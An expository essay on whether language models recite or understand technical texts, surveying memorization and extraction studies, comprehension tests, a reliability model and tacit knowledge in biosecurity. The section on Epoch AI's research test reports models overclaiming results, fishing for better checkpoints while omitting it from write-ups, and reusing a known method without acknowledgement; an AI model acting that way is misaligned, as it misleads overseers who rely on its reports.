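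Multiplying the number of weights in a model by ten raised the share of passages it recited by 19 percentage points. A GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion weights completed 40% of the passages. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on different data, completed only about 6%, mostly number sequences and common phrases, so larger models' better guessing doesn't fully explain the increase.

A larger model does not always recite more, however. A model from another family, OPT, had 66 billion weights but recited a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which had 125 million. OPT's training data partly overlapped with the Pile, and its developers had removed duplicates.

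Models also reproduced more passages when given a longer prompt. The largest GPT-Neo model could complete 33% of passages after 50 tokens of the true text and 65% after 450. Longer prompts are more useful to someone auditing a model, who already has the text, than to someone trying to extract the text, who would first need a page or so of it.

### How much a model can store

A model cannot memorize all its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the limit by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no grammar or meaning to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them.

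Each sequence had 64 tokens, chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Each choice takes 11 bits of information, so a sequence contains 704 bits. As Morris and colleagues added sequences, the models memorized all of them until they reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter (another word for a weight). At that rate, a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,100 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

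The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels, and describes its measurements as amounts that models stored, not as upper limits. Earlier work cited by Morris and colleagues put the capacity for facts at around 2 bits per parameter.

Even at the highest of these figures, a model could store only a tiny part of its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits each, its parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of the training text. The comparison is rough, because the measured models were far smaller and ordinary text can be compressed. But the limit applies to the total, so it doesn't rule out any particular text. A one-page recipe of 2,000 characters takes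 up 16,000 bits uncompressed, which would fit into about 4,400 of the 8 billion parameters.

When Morris and colleagues instead trained models on ordinary text with all duplicates removed, the models memorized until their capacity was full and then relied more on general patterns. With enough training text, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen.

A few texts were exceptions to that average. The texts a model memorized most tended to be those with the rarest words. In a mostly English dataset, 17 of the 20 most memorized passages contained text in other languages, and a model could recite one Japanese passage in full when given a single token.

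### Recitation of whole books

A model can recall a few works in full even when its average recall across a large dataset is low. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that developers had used for training. For each book, they calculated how much of the text lay in 50-token passages that a model could reproduce when given the preceding 50 tokens.

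Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. But it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same collection, the figure was below 0.4%.

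Many books were somewhere in between. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the extractable share was about 12.5% with prompts of 50 tokens and almost 80% with prompts of 800. Several models from different developers had memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that many websites repeat.

Commercial chatbots can also reproduce books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked two models available in 2025 to continue *Harry Potter* from its opening. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the book and Grok 3 produced 70.3%, counting only long stretches of nearly exact text. Across the eleven copyrighted books and four commercial models in the study, most attempts yielded 10% of a book or less.

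### Near recall and invented filler

A recitation can be inexact in harmless or harmful ways. The poem and a line from a bread recipe show the difference:

| Kind of recall | Poem | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Tyger Tyger, burning bright, / In the forests of the night | Stir 7 g of dried yeast into 300 ml of lukewarm water |
| Near | Tiger, tiger, burning bright, / In the forests of the night | Stir 7g dried yeast into 300ml of lukewarm water |
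| With invented filler | Tyger Tyger, burning bright, / In the shadows of the night | Stir 7 g of dried yeast into 300 ml of boiling water |

Tests that require an exact match miss many passages that a model can reproduce almost word for word. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted a 50-token passage as extractable if the model's version differed from the original by at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, this raised the extractable share of a sample of Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. Llama 2 70B could produce 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* only in this inexact form, and for four-fifths of them the estimated chance of exact wording was zero. The changes were mostly to spelling, punctuation and minor grammar, perhaps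 because the training data included several editions.

Counting edits does not measure how much each one matters. Replacing "lukewarm" with "boiling" in a bread recipe is as small a change as replacing "forests" with "shadows" in a poem, and a test that allows five edits could accept both. That is reasonable for copyright and privacy, the concerns behind this research. But while the wrong word in the poem spoils only one line, boiling water kills the yeast, and the dough will not rise even if the cook follows the rest of the recipe perfectly.

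Errors also add up over a procedure. Suppose a recipe has 20 details that all matter, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model will get the whole recipe right only about 36% of the time. Many details in a real recipe can vary without ruining the bread, but a recitation that is 95% accurate may still be much less than 95% as useful as the original.

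Invented filler is hard to spot because it usually reads as well as the true text. In one of Carlini and colleagues' examples, the prompt ended partway through a saying about how people receive new ideas. The largest model completed the saying as in the training data and attributed it to William James. The next largest began correctly, then made up a different ending and attributed it to George Bernard Shaw. A still smaller model produced a different saying and attributed it to Thomas Paine. The researchers describe such completions from smaller models as on topic and grammatical, but wrong in meaning.

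A baker would notice the boiling water, which a beginner might miss. The skilled user in the second hypothesis could therefore correct some of the filler. However, even a professional could miss a plausible but wrong resting time for an unfamiliar regional bread, because they couldn't work out the original recipe's time from general knowledge of baking.

### How often current models guess

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess when they do not know a fact. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it fails to answer correctly:

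hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

"OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

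The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and six wrongly, its rate is 60%, or six out of the remaining ten. If it answers 40 correctly and six wrongly, its rate is 10%, or six out of the remaining 60.

The test consists of factual questions, not recitations of long texts, so it doesn't measure how much of a recited procedure a model would make up. A model that declines to answer when a user asks how long a dough should rest might still supply a time when reciting the whole recipe. If the same caution did carry over to recitation, an incomplete recipe would be more useful, because the cook would see which number to look up instead of unknowingly using an invented one.

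### What this implies for rare technical texts

No one has published a measurement of how much hazardous technical text language models can recite. The studies of verbatim recall used novels, Wikipedia articles, web pages and artificial data, so any conclusion about hazardous texts must be inferred from different material.

Models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data, so they probably recall most rare technical texts poorly. The training data is likely to contain far fewer copies of a specialist paper than of *Harry Potter*, and most of the 200 books were barely extractable even from models trained on them. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the models they studied rarely memorized text that appeared only once.

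They also expected much larger models to memorize many passages from just a handful of copies, and current models are much larger. Unusual vocabulary may make a text easier to memorize, as it did for the Japanese passage. Zhang and colleagues found that lists, tables and other unconventional formats were among the most memorized texts. But these results come from small models, and Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on the same data 60 times, far more than is usual for large models. An English technical paper is also much less unusual in an English dataset than a Japanese sentence is.

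A model may recall some parts of a text more accurately than others. It could accurately reproduce standard passages that many authors repeat, like the famous quotations from *Beloved*, but guess the details that appear in only one source. The parts it reproduces best would then be the easiest for a user to find elsewhere.

This weakens the second hypothesis, at least where the model has to rely on its weights, because a text that is hard to find elsewhere probably has few copies in the training data. There are exceptions, since a developer may have trained on material that is behind a paywall or has since disappeared from the web. A search tool could also put the text in the model's context, so the model would not need to have memorized it.

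Verbatim tests can also underestimate what a model retains. When many sources describe the same method in different words, a model may be able to paraphrase the method correctly even if it has memorized none of them exactly. For someone who wants to use the method, a correct paraphrase could be as good as the original text.

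## Testing whether a model understands what it can recite

To find out whether a model understands a recipe or has only memorized it, researchers change the question so that the memorized text no longer supplies the answer. Four ways of doing this, with bread examples, are:

| Test | What the model has learned or said | What the researcher then asks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Very hot water kills yeast" | What happens to the microorganism in dough if the cook adds boiling water? |
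| Reversal | "Very hot water kills yeast" | What kills yeast? |
| Application | A correct definition of "proving" (leaving dough to rise) | Is dough at the back of the freezer proving? |
| Scenario | "The baker Ana sold a loaf to the teacher Ben" | Which teacher bought the loaf? |

### Rewording a question

If a model can answer a question only in its original wording, it has probably memorized the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested this with six models and 100 questions from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-4o, one of the six models, wrote two new versions of each question. The paraphrased version used different words. The indirect version described the main people or things instead of naming them. For example, an indirect question about yeast might refer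 to "the microorganism that makes bread rise".

On average, the models answered 61.5% of the original questions correctly, 56.4% of the paraphrases and 54.5% of the indirect versions. Qwen3-235B scored highest on the originals, at 83.3%, but fell to 68.8% on the indirect versions. GPT-4o scored about 59% on both the originals and the indirect versions, and nearly nine points higher on the paraphrases. Accuracy on the indirect versions dropped by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, but by only 2.1 points in history.

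The models kept most of their accuracy, and some of the loss may be unrelated to memorization. An indirect question is harder even for someone who understands the subject, because they first have to work out what it refers to. GPT-4o may also have introduced mistakes or ambiguities when it rewrote the questions, or favoured its own phrasing.

The scores are also unreliable. With about 17 questions per subject, one question changes a model's score in that subject by almost six points. The paper gives the average score on the original questions as 61.5% in one place and 66.0% in another, so the average drop is either 7.0 or 11.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the originals, hardly better than guessing among four options, possibly because of an error in collecting or scoring its answers.

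### Test questions in the training data

Researchers reword test questions partly because of benchmark contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two forms. If the training data contained the test questions or near-copies of them, the test may measure only memorization. If it contained thousands of similar questions, the model may answer by completing a familiar pattern. A model that has seen three school maths problems of one type may need to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may hardly need to reason.

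Outsiders usually cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, so they look for indirect signs that it contained the test questions. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found both a substantial part of the wording and the correct answer for 13.8% of them. They also showed the models each question with the correct option marked and one wrong option hidden, and asked them to write the hidden one. The models reproduced it word for word 14.2% of the time. An exact match is hard to produce without having seen the question, although some wrong options are easy to guess from the others.

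In another test, the models had to fill in a word missing from the question, and got it right 47.4% of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar compare this with a chance rate near zero, which assumes that a model that hadn't seen the question would pick words at random from the whole vocabulary. But anyone who knows English and the subject can fill in many such blanks. Their main figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorization, therefore probably overstates how many the models had memorized.

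Xu and colleagues tried to remove the familiar wording altogether with TrinEval, a method that reduces a question to its subject, the property being tested and any necessary context. By this measure, the open models they tested had mastered 19.0% of the points of knowledge in MMLU and held another 19.6% by rote. The remaining 61.4% fell somewhere in between, so most points could not be classified as either memorized or understood.

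### Reversing a learned relation

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that had learned that A is B often could not answer questions that required knowing that B is A. Someone who understands that Ana is the owner of the bakery also knows who owns it, so the failure looked like clear evidence that models stored strings of words rather than facts.

Learning a connection in only one direction would matter for troubleshooting. Instructions usually go from cause to effect (very hot water kills the yeast, so the dough stays flat), while a cook with a flat loaf has to work back from the effect to the cause. A model that had learned only the first direction might recite the warning about hot water perfectly but fail to suggest hot water as the cause when the cook described the loaf.

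But the reversal test is narrow. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, object that research on the reversal curse has mainly used simple cases with two entities and treated the problem as one of word order. Passing the test does not prove much either, because many relations appear in both directions in the training data. People also have trouble with reversal, for example when reciting the alphabet backwards. The original finding concerns models from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest, as an early demonstration that a model's recall can be much more rigid than its fluent answers suggest.

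### Applying a concept the model has just defined

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could use concepts that they could define. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and it correctly said so when asked whether the word rhymed. The researchers call such a failure a "potemkin", after the fake villages with impressive fronts and nothing behind them.

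They begin with the reason that short exams work for people. In principle, a student could misunderstand haiku in endless ways. In practice, students make a limited number of predictable mistakes, such as believing that the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven, and a few well-chosen questions will expose them. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Let *f* be one person's way of sorting every possible example into right and wrong, let *f*\* be the correct way, and let *F*ₕ be all the ways that people actually sort them. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is the smallest set for which

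*f* ∈ *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S* together imply *f* = *f*\*

Any person who answers every question in *S* correctly understands the concept. This guarantee covers only the ways people misunderstand a concept, so a model could pass the same exam on haiku while misunderstanding haiku in a way no student would.

The experiment covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. The models failed at producing examples 40% of the time and at editing them equally often.

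The paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 for judging examples, which means the models were wrong about 27% of the time. Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 correspond to guessing.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to say whether that example fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.03. Some models therefore lacked a stable idea of the concept, while others had a consistent idea that was sometimes wrong.

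This is the most direct evidence that a model can state something without being able to use it. Its main weakness is the lack of a human comparison group. The researchers judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they did not measure how often people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet fail to write or repair one. Giving a definition is also an easy test. When models also had to classify several examples correctly, those that passed did only modestly better on further examples. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the concepts had little to do with practical procedures.

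### Answering from a described scenario

A model can also memorize a description of an event without being able to identify who did what. Ma and colleagues made up 500 one-sentence facts, such as "Film director Paxton presented a new movie concept to producer Helen and actor Blake," which could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They wrote ten versions of each fact and trained ten small open models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, on all 5,000 sentences.

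During training, the models received the beginning of each sentence, up to the first verb, and learned to produce the rest. Afterwards they completed 76% to 87% of the training sentences word for word. The researchers then gave them 1,581 new unfinished sentences about the same facts. One asked for the name of the director who had pitched a film to Helen and Blake. The models gave exactly the right answer only 10% to 24% of the time.

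Part of this gap came from the unfamiliar form of the prompts. When Ma and colleagues also trained the models on 30% of the new prompts and tested them on the rest, the share of exact answers rose to between 16% and 31%. Strict scoring also accounts for some of the gap, because a model that gave the right name and then kept writing got no credit for an exact answer.

The design also made some of the prompts very similar to a reversal test. In the example, the model had practised producing the words that follow "Film director Paxton presented" and was then prompted for a name that came before them. The paper contrasts the models with a human who effortlessly understands the sentence about Paxton, but that person can see the sentence, while the models had to answer from memory after learning hundreds of similar ones. A fairer comparison would be with people who had drilled 500 sentence endings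 for an exam and then faced a different kind of question, and they might well do badly too.

Even so, the experiment shows that training can produce nearly pure recall. This also matters to anyone who trains a small open model on specialist texts, because the model may learn to reproduce the texts long before it can answer questions about them.

### Whether recall and reasoning separate inside a model

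All four tests are based on a model's answers. Other researchers have looked for a difference in the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a model's ability to recite while preserving its other abilities.

Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which is roughly how sharply the model's predictions get worse when someone nudges the weights in a given direction. Each memorized text has a few very sensitive directions, but these differ from text to text, so the directions used for recitation looked mostly flat when the researchers averaged over many texts. Directions that the model uses for nearly everything, such as those for grammar, stayed sensitive.

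In mathematical terms, the method writes the weights *W* of part of the model as a sum of simple components:

*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ

Each component has an estimated curvature, λᵢμⱼ. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this in three layers of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights.

Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorized passages word for word, and afterwards 3.4%. On a separate set of famous historical quotations, the figure fell to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered much less:

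| Ability | Performance after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edited model was therefore close to the "comprehension only" row of the table in the first section. It could recite almost nothing, but it could still reason and answer questions about a text it was given.

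The edit did not fully separate recitation from reasoning. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic seems to depend on some of the same narrow, specialized directions as recitation. Accuracy barely changed on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by as much as 78% on rare ones, such as a company's chief executive. The edited model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues did not do the reverse experiment of removing reasoning while leaving recitation intact.

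Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, approached the same issue from the training data. They estimated how much each of 5 million documents had contributed to a model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. To measure this exactly, they would have had to retrain the model without each document in turn. They instead used an approximation called an influence function:

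influence of document *x* = −∇*f* ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*)

Here ∇*L*(*x*) is the direction in which learning from *x* changes the weights, ∇*f* describes how the answer depends on the weights, and *H* is the curvature of the loss. A document has a large influence if learning from it changes the weights in a way that affects the answer.

The models relied on different documents for each factual question. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of these questions with a 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with a 35-billion-parameter model. For mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared among the most influential documents, even when it was in the full set of 5 million. Documents that helped with one question about the slope of a line tended to help with other slope questions, even when the numbers differed. Many of these documents showed how to calculate a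 slope, using formulas or code.

The models solved these problems by applying a general method learned from many examples, not by looking up the answers. Ruis and colleagues studied only arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, and chose problems the models could already solve reliably, so the result may not extend to harder reasoning. They also examined only a sample of the training data, 5 million documents.

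Together, the two studies suggest that recall and reasoning are partly separate, with factual knowledge somewhere between them. In ordinary training, models acquire both at once from the same texts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to separate them by training a model on abstract, rule-generated data before any ordinary text. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of rule-generated data improve particular reasoning skills. If a model can learn some of its reasoning from data with no facts in it, evaluators who find that it has not memorized a text can infer little about how well it could use that text.

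### An attempt to rediscover a training method

The tests so far used short questions and mostly older or smaller models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a much more demanding test by the research group Epoch AI. Two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a new way of training language models. The target was a method from a recent human-written paper, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours on specialized chips for its experiments and no internet access.

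Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for speed lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Sol's gains seem to have come from copying techniques it already had access to. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned it in its write-up.

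Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partially reconstructing SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several failed experiments. None of the models matched the original result, even when given the paper's text.

These poor results are not a good measure of comprehension, because most human experts would also fail to reinvent a particular paper on demand. The results for the newer models are more informative about recall. Knowing the method helped Astra a great deal, so recall was useful to a skilled user, in this case the model itself. But it was not enough to reproduce the result, and Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

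This was a single task, and models do better on some other research problems. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition program to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. Fable 5 contributed new ideas, while two other models mostly adjusted existing settings. The goal was narrower than Epoch's and much easier to measure.

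### New mathematics

The strongest evidence that leading models can do more than recite comes from mathematics, because a proof of a problem that is still unsolved cannot be in the training data. Claims of such proofs still need checking, since a solution may have been published and forgotten. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them were already in earlier papers. In those cases, a model could have been reciting a solution that experts had overlooked.

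That explanation does not work for the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had tried to solve for decades. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. A bounded linear operator is a rule for moving the points of a space, and Hilbert spaces extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The rotation of a globe, for example, moves nearly every point but leaves the axis where it is. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that does not map any smaller part of the space into itself, and Anthropic released the proof on December 2, 2026.

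*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-readable version of the proof, which three separate proof-checking programs then accepted. The audit also confirmed that the proof concerns Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for some Banach spaces, a broader class that need not have a notion of angle, so a model that had only adapted the wording of those counterexamples would have proved something already known.

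The model surely used techniques from its training data, as mathematicians use techniques from textbooks. But it had to choose and combine them to produce an object that nobody had described, and get every step right. Judged by performance, this is comprehension of the relevant mathematics.

The same model may not understand every other subject as well. Mathematics has an unusual advantage because a proof checker can quickly and reliably test each attempt. A model can easily try many approaches and discard the failures, much as Kieras and Bovair's participants could on their control panel. Even a correct proof doesn't always come with an explanation that people can follow. Six checkers accepted Claude's 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Novaknown reports that nobody can explain why it works.

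Models have also improved very quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on them. Findings that GPT-4o could not complete a rhyme, or that a 7-billion-weight model could not name a film director, are therefore poor evidence of what leading models can do at the end of 2026.

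Recall without comprehension fairly describes small models freshly trained on a set of texts, and the 2024 and 2025 models on some of the concepts they could define. It does not describe leading models in general. When a leading model can recite a procedure, it is safer to assume that it can also explain much of it and suggest changes, unless tests in that subject show otherwise.

### How far the comparison with human learners holds

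Models resemble the people in the experiments on rote learning in several ways. Two models can do equally well on recall and very differently on other tasks, as Mayer's students Becky and Carla did. Models also depend partly on surface features, and do worse when a familiar question takes an unfamiliar form, as students did when a device they knew had a new layout. A model trained to give one kind of response may not be able to use the same information in another.

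Comparing models to people is less reliable for inferring one ability from another. A person who can recite a long technical text has usually spent many hours on it and picked up some of the meaning, but a model can memorize a passage because the training data contained many copies, whether or not it learned to use the contents. The opposite inference also fails. A student who remembers nothing of a textbook probably cannot apply it, but Merullo and colleagues' edited model lost nearly all its ability to recite and still reasoned roughly as well as before.

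Models also fail less predictably than students do. A teacher who finds that a student has misunderstood haiku can expect the same mistake in the next poem. GPT-4o's answers often contradicted its own examples, so one answer from such a model, right or wrong, is weak evidence of how it would answer a similar question. An evaluator therefore needs many more questions, in more varied forms, than a teacher needs to be equally confident about a student.

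People who have learned by rote often notice when a problem goes beyond what they know. The students who had memorized the formula for a parallelogram said that they hadn't been taught the new shapes yet. A model in the same position may still answer confidently, as Sol and Fable 5 did when they oversold methods that had achieved little. A user who cannot judge the answer may not be able to tell that the model lacks understanding until they try the advice and it fails.

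## What stands between written instructions and a result

If a language model recites a bread recipe perfectly, the cook still has to bake the bread, and the recipe leaves out much of what baking requires. If the model can only recite, the cook has to supply the rest or find help elsewhere.

### What a recitation leaves to the user

The cook first has to choose materials. The recipe may list strong white flour, but flour from some mills absorbs more water, and the shop may have only a different kind of yeast. Technical protocols have the same problem, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Water, equipment, supplies and local expertise always differ from those of the laboratory where the protocol was written, so users have to adapt even a flawless text.

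The cook also has to judge whether each step worked. "Knead until smooth and elastic" is clear only to someone who has felt dough at that stage. A beginner may stop too early and not find out until the loaf comes out of the oven hours later. The delay can be much longer in laboratory work. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, Olvera writes that a person in an improvised laboratory might not understand for weeks, if ever, why their work keeps failing.

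Finally, the cook has to fix whatever goes wrong. A flat loaf can result from dead yeast, a cold kitchen, too much salt or too little time, and each has a different remedy. A recited recipe contains only the remedies its author wrote down. Kieras and Bovair's rote learners handled about half the faults on their control panel, but they had practised a response to every one of them.

### Who has to understand the procedure

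The missing judgment can come from the user, the model or somebody else, as long as it is available when something goes wrong. Some of it can also be built into equipment. The designers of a bread machine have already worked out the times and temperatures, so its owner doesn't have to. However, the sociologist Harry Collins has argued that people need unwritten know-how even to use a bread machine with a manual.

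A model that only recites a procedure doesn't supply the understanding that a novice lacks and an expert already has. With a bread recipe, for example, an expert can choose the flour, feel the dough and correct some of the mistakes in the recitation.

A novice with a model that understands bread is in a third position. The model cannot touch the dough, so it depends on what the novice notices and reports, and a novice who thinks the dough looks fine won't ask about it. Photographs and video can help, and Olvera mentions AI systems that give feedback on video of laboratory work as it happens. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people without enough knowledge of a field cannot tell whether a model's instructions or remedies contain critical errors. An expert can judge the advice better but still has to test it in the laboratory.

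There is little evidence about expert users. The press article *Bio hazards* reports that Anthropic's models helped PhD-level experts work much faster and write better protocols than experts with only the internet. All the protocols still contained critical errors that would have made them fail in a real experiment. These models could do far more than recite, so the result doesn't show how much experts gain from recall alone, but it does suggest that expert users miss some mistakes.

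Expertise is also narrow. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Anyone who had already built one of the simpler versions could make another in a few days, and would hardly need a recited text. Among experts, such a text most helps those who know the field but have never carried out the procedure. The same person may be an expert at one stage of a long project and a novice at the next.

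### A simple reliability model

The following model illustrates why repair matters so much. Its numbers are invented and do not describe any real procedure.

Suppose a procedure has *n* steps, and each succeeds at the first attempt with probability *p*. If a step fails, someone notices and repairs the failure with probability *r*. Each step then ends well with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*, and the chance that the whole procedure succeeds is

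*P* = (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)ⁿ

With 20 steps, *p* = 0.95 and no repairs (*r* = 0), the chance of success is about 36%, the same as for the earlier recitation with 20 details. It rises to 67% if *r* = 0.6 and to 90% if *r* = 0.9. Repair matters more in longer procedures. With 50 steps, the chance of success falls to 8% without repair, but only to 78% with *r* = 0.9.

To repair a failure, someone must notice it and then fix it, so *r* is the product of those two chances. The next table again uses 20 steps and *p* = 0.95, with invented values for different users.

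| User and model | Notices a failure | Fixes it once noticed | *r* | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, model that only recites | 30% | 30% | 0.09 | 39% |
| Novice, model that can suggest repairs | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | 48% |
| Novice, model that also teaches what to look for | 80% | 90% | 0.72 | 75% |
| Expert, model that only recites | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | 83% |
| Expert, model that can suggest repairs | 90% | 95% | 0.86 | 86% |

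With these numbers, a model that understands the procedure adds up to 36 percentage points for the novice and three for the expert. Most of the novice's gain comes from learning to notice failures. A model that gives excellent answers to questions about failures would add only nine points if the novice rarely knew when to ask.

The model's two main assumptions, that steps are independent and that a failed step can easily be repeated, are both unsafe. An oven that runs hot can spoil several steps at once. Cooks also differ in skill. If half of them complete each step 99% of the time and the other half 91%, the average is still 95%, but about 48% of cooks succeed without any repairs, not 36%. A baker who ruins the dough at step 15 may have to go back to step 1, and one who has run out of flour cannot retry at all.

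Someone who can repeat the whole procedure may not need to repair individual steps. If each attempt has a 36% chance of success and failures are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 89%. But if the model has invented a resting time, a cook who trusts the text will get the same bad loaf five times. The trial and error that helped people on the control panel required them to vary what they did and see the result at once.

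The model also treats every step as essential and equally difficult, and every repair as complete. Many real procedures tolerate small errors, which would raise *p*. The expert would probably also have a higher *p* than the novice, so the table may understate the difference between them.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

How large *p* and *r* are for a given user depends partly on tacit knowledge, the know-how that instructions leave out. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organization SecureBio, distinguish three kinds:

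- **Weak** tacit knowledge is expert judgment that somebody could write down, or already has, but that often stays unwritten or hard to find. A baker may know that one brand of flour needs extra water and never have thought to mention it.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as shaping a loaf so that its surface tightens without tearing.
- **Communal** tacit knowledge belongs to a group. A bakery's night shift may cope smoothly with a broken oven although no single worker could describe everything the others do.

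Collins uses a similar scheme in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. The counterpart of weak tacit knowledge is "relational" knowledge, which is tacit only because an expert is keeping a secret or doesn't realize what the learner needs to hear. Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not "collective" knowledge, as far as anyone can foresee. For example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on a community's standards.

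### The case that tacit knowledge is a real barrier

Published work can be hard to repeat, as a harmless example from physics shows. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) followed physicists measuring the Q of sapphire crystals, which is higher the more slowly vibrations die away in them. A Moscow team had reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature. For about 20 years nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million, although several groups wanted sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors.

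In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still did not measure a high Q. The Moscow physicist came back in 1999, and after another week they measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

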